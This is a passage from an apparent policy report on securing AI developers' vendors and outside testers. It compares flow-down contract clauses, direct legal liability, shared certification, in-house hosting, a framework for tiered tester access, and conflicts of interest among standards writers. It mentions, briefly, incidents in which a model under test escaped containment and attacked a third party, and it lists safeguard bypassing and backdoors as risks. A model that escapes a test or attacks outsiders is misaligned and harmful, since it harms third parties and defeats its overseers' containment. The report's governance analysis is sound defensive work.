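Vendors can monitor remote workers through their computers, as Mercor reportedly does, and this might catch someone copying instructions. But the lawsuits allege that the breach exposed screenshots of workers' computers, which could contain both private information and the developers' tasks. A vendor that monitors its workers therefore needs to delete the recordings quickly, or it will have more sensitive data to protect.

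### Passing duties down by contract

A developer, or a government that regulates it, can try to control its vendors in several ways:

| Method | Who can detect a breach | Who can punish the vendor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-down clauses | The vendor, and the developer if it can inspect | The developer, by ending the contract | The developer may need the vendor |
| Direct legal liability | The vendor, and a regulator with inspectors | The regulator or a court | Some vendors are too poor or too far away to pay |
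| Shared certification | The certifying body | That body, by withdrawing the certificate, and customers who then leave | One mistake misleads every customer |
| In-house work | The developer | No vendor to punish; a regulator could act against the developer | The developer loses outside skills and independence |

A flow-down clause is a contract term that obliges a supplier to meet a requirement and pass it on to its own suppliers. The best-known American example is DFARS 252.204-7012, which requires defence contractors to protect sensitive information.

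Suppose an aircraft maker hires a software firm, which hires a small testing company. Under the clause, the aircraft maker must protect "covered defense information" with a set of federal security controls. It must also include the clause, unaltered except for the companies' names, in any subcontract that involves such information. The software firm must then do the same in its contract with the testing company.

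If the testing company discovers an intrusion that affects the information, it must report the intrusion to the Pentagon within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. It also gives the report's number to the software firm, so the companies further up the contracting chain know something has happened. The Pentagon can then ask to examine the equipment.

The Pentagon therefore hears about a breach at a company with which it has no contract. Its power to punish that company is weaker, because it can withhold work from the aircraft maker but usually has to rely on the aircraft maker to act against subcontractors. A subcontractor that lied about its security may be liable under fraud law. Many contractors neglected basic controls despite the clause, so somebody has to check that they comply.

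An AI developer could write a similar clause now. The clause would have to define what it protects, which should include weights, access to unreleased models, training instructions, login details and users' data. A firm deadline would have helped in the Mixpanel case, where OpenAI waited up to 16 days for the dataset that showed which customers to warn.

But under a private clause, the vendor would normally report only to the developer, which may prefer not to disclose the reports. Google waited about seven weeks to tell the public about Gemini. A law requiring the clause could also require the vendor to report to a public agency, as the Pentagon's clause does.

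Flow-down clauses also bind only suppliers that have signed a contract. LiteLLM is free software, and its maintainers had never promised Mercor anything. A clause could have required Mercor to check new versions before installing them, and perhaps to keep its customers' instructions on separate systems, but it couldn't have made the maintainers more careful.

The main penalty for a vendor is losing the contract, and developers are reluctant to impose it on a vendor they need. If a vendor earns equal amounts from five developers, losing one reduces its revenue by 20%. It can survive that and may replace the customer within months. Losing all five at once would probably destroy it, but each developer would rather keep the vendor for itself while the others leave.

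### Making vendors answer to the law

American health law also relied on contracts at first. HIPAA, the health records law, originally bound hospitals and insurers but not the billing firms and data processors that worked for them. A hospital had to make each of these "business associates" sign a contract promising to protect patients' records. If a billing firm broke its promise, the hospital could end the contract, but the health department couldn't fine the firm.

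Congress changed this in 2009, when it made business associates directly responsible for security. A federal rule in 2013 extended the duty to their subcontractors. If a billing firm keeps its backups with a storage company, both must assess their own risks and protect the records. The storage company must report a breach to the billing firm, which must tell the hospital. The department can fine any of the three, and the contracts are still required.

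A similar law for frontier AI would have let a regulator investigate Mercor even if every customer had wanted to carry on as before. It could cover any company with access to a developer's weights, unreleased models or confidential training instructions. Access is a better test than size, since a five-person testing firm might have deeper access than a labelling company with thousands of workers.

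The number of companies might be manageable. If each of the 12 developers with published safety policies had 50 vendors and they shared none, the law would cover 600 vendors. An agency with 60 inspectors could assign ten to each, far fewer than the health department's investigators handle. But the list would be much longer if it included the vendors' own suppliers. Routine inspections could focus on vendors that have access to model weights or unreleased models, or that several developers share. The rest would have to report breaches and could be fined afterwards.

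Fines don't work well on small companies. A testing firm worth $10 million could cause $1 billion of damage but lose at most $10 million, so it has little financial reason to care about the rest. A vendor abroad may ignore a fine. A legislature could require vendors to carry insurance, or make the developer pay what the vendor can't. Making the developer pay would also give it a reason to choose careful vendors and share less with them.

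Even if vendors are directly liable, developers should keep monitoring their security. A developer may stop doing so if it thinks a regulator is watching them. Health law partly avoids this problem by leaving the hospital's own duties in place.

### One certificate for every customer

A vendor with five customers may have to answer five questionnaires and admit five sets of auditors. A shared certificate would replace most of that with one examination. It would also help when each customer assumes that another has already checked. Four of the world's largest AI companies used Irregular's tests, and none found the open connection until one of them did a review.

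The certifying body would look for weaknesses and could withdraw a vendor's certificate. Losing the certificate would hurt the vendor only if developers refused to use uncertified vendors. The certifier would also need protection from commercial pressure, like any other auditor paid by the companies it audits.

A yearly certificate could easily miss what went wrong at Irregular, because a network that is isolated when the auditor visits in January can be connected to the internet in April. The certificate should instead require testing vendors to try to reach an outside address from within the simulated network before every high-risk test, and to start the model only after the attempt fails. It could also require a person or program to read the logs during the test. Anthropic writes that both measures would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

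### Bringing the work in-house

A developer could avoid vendors by doing the work itself. This seems practical for web analytics but is much harder for training data, because the developer would need thousands of doctors, lawyers and engineers for short periods. A company with 3,000 employees that took on 5,000 data workers would more than double its number of insiders, and many of them would soon leave.

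The developer could instead use the vendor's workers but keep the data on its own systems. Workers would log in to those systems, see one task at a time and have no way to download it. The vendor would still recruit and pay the workers, but a thief who broke into the vendor would find payroll records and few training instructions. A worker could still photograph the screen, but each worker would see only a small part of the data.

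In-house testing lacks the independence that is the reason for hiring outsiders. It doesn't guarantee containment either. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI distinguishes from the incidents at its outside testers, also began in a test.

A developer can keep using outside testers but host the tests itself. The testers would design the tasks and read the results, while the model ran on the developer's machines under the developer's monitoring. In the Mythos case, this might have let Anthropic notice unfamiliar users itself instead of relying on the contractor to do so. But the testers would depend on the developer for their view of the model, so they would need to see the raw logs and be free to publish a complaint if the developer obstructed them.

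### How much access does a tester need?

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) tries to reconcile testers' need for access with the risk of leaks by matching protections to the level of access. The paper was written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, and draws on three workshops and other consultations, with 39 experts in all.

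They distinguish six types of access, from sending questions to a model to examining its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. With "black-box" access a tester sees only the model's answers. With "white-box" access the tester can examine the weights themselves. The framework then rates each type of access against seven security risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
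- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that lasts longer than it should

Hurel and colleagues assign measures against these risks to the developer, the tester or both. The measures include technical controls, procedures and contract terms, and follow ordinary security principles, such as giving people only the access they need, and only for as long as they need it.

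A single access rule for all testers would give some too much access or others too little. A tester checking whether a model will help someone make a poison can work by asking it questions and reading its answers, through a login that expires after two weeks. A tester looking for a backdoor planted during training may need the weights, and should probably work at the developer's site, on a machine that can't copy them.

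The framework fits the Mythos case well, since the forum's users reportedly relied on a contractor's credentials. It fits the Irregular case less well, because none of its seven headings covers a model escaping a test and attacking someone else. When the framework appeared in May 2026, some of those tests had already gone wrong, but nobody had noticed. A revised version should add a heading for this risk.

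Complete isolation isn't always the right answer to that risk. According to CyberScoop, Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, so a sealed test may underestimate what a model can do. That seems right, but the developer and the tester both benefit from a realistic test, while third parties bear much of the risk if it goes wrong.

OpenAI planned to review how it decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and when a test must stop. Such a review is useful, but decisions about the riskiest tests shouldn't rest only with the two companies that want the results. They could at least give advance notice to a public agency that has the power to object, and name someone who can shut the test down at any hour.

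### Writing the rules and selling the tests

A company that tests frontier models learns things that standards writers need to know, but it also earns money when standards require more testing. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda that Irregular's staff helped write, is unusually open about this conflict.

Gekker and colleagues say that some of their recommendations could bring Irregular more business. One of these, specifications for top-tier attack tests, ranked second of all the projects for cost-effectiveness. Two of the three authors from Irregular co-founded the company and own part of it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop that produced the rankings, so the conflict of interest extends to the method as well as the text. Another author co-founded a start-up that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, and the paper recommends work on such monitoring.

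RAND asked its independent reviewers to judge whether the method could systematically favour the authors with conflicts, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This is a serious safeguard that many industry standards lack. But reviewers notice weak arguments more easily than missing topics. None of the ten projects ranked most important is specifically about testing vendors' security. That may have nothing to do with Irregular, since the other participants voted too, and most people paid little attention to the subject before July 2026.

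The same few organisations appear elsewhere. Google supported the Royal United Services Institute's work, and Hurel and colleagues thank one of Irregular's co-founders for taking part. Irregular also lists Google as a customer, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. This overlap is hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists, and excluding everyone with a commercial interest would leave people who have never run such a test to write the standards.

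Separating advice from decisions would be more practical. Testing vendors could supply drafts, data and accounts of their failures, while a body without testing contracts decided which measures to require. No one should vote on whether to make a service they sell compulsory. Irregular sells to governments as well as developers, so an agency that asked it to help write a standard should hire someone else to check whether developers meet the standard, and a third party to check Irregular.

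Irregular now plans a white paper on how to run hacking tests safely, and OpenAI intends to contribute. Both have learned from the incidents, which could make the paper valuable. But they also have an interest in a standard that treats the incidents as simple setup errors, so it is important to know how often such errors occurred. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular's post-mortem left out the total number of incidents. A standards body should ask for that number, and for the logs behind it, before it adopts anything from the white paper.
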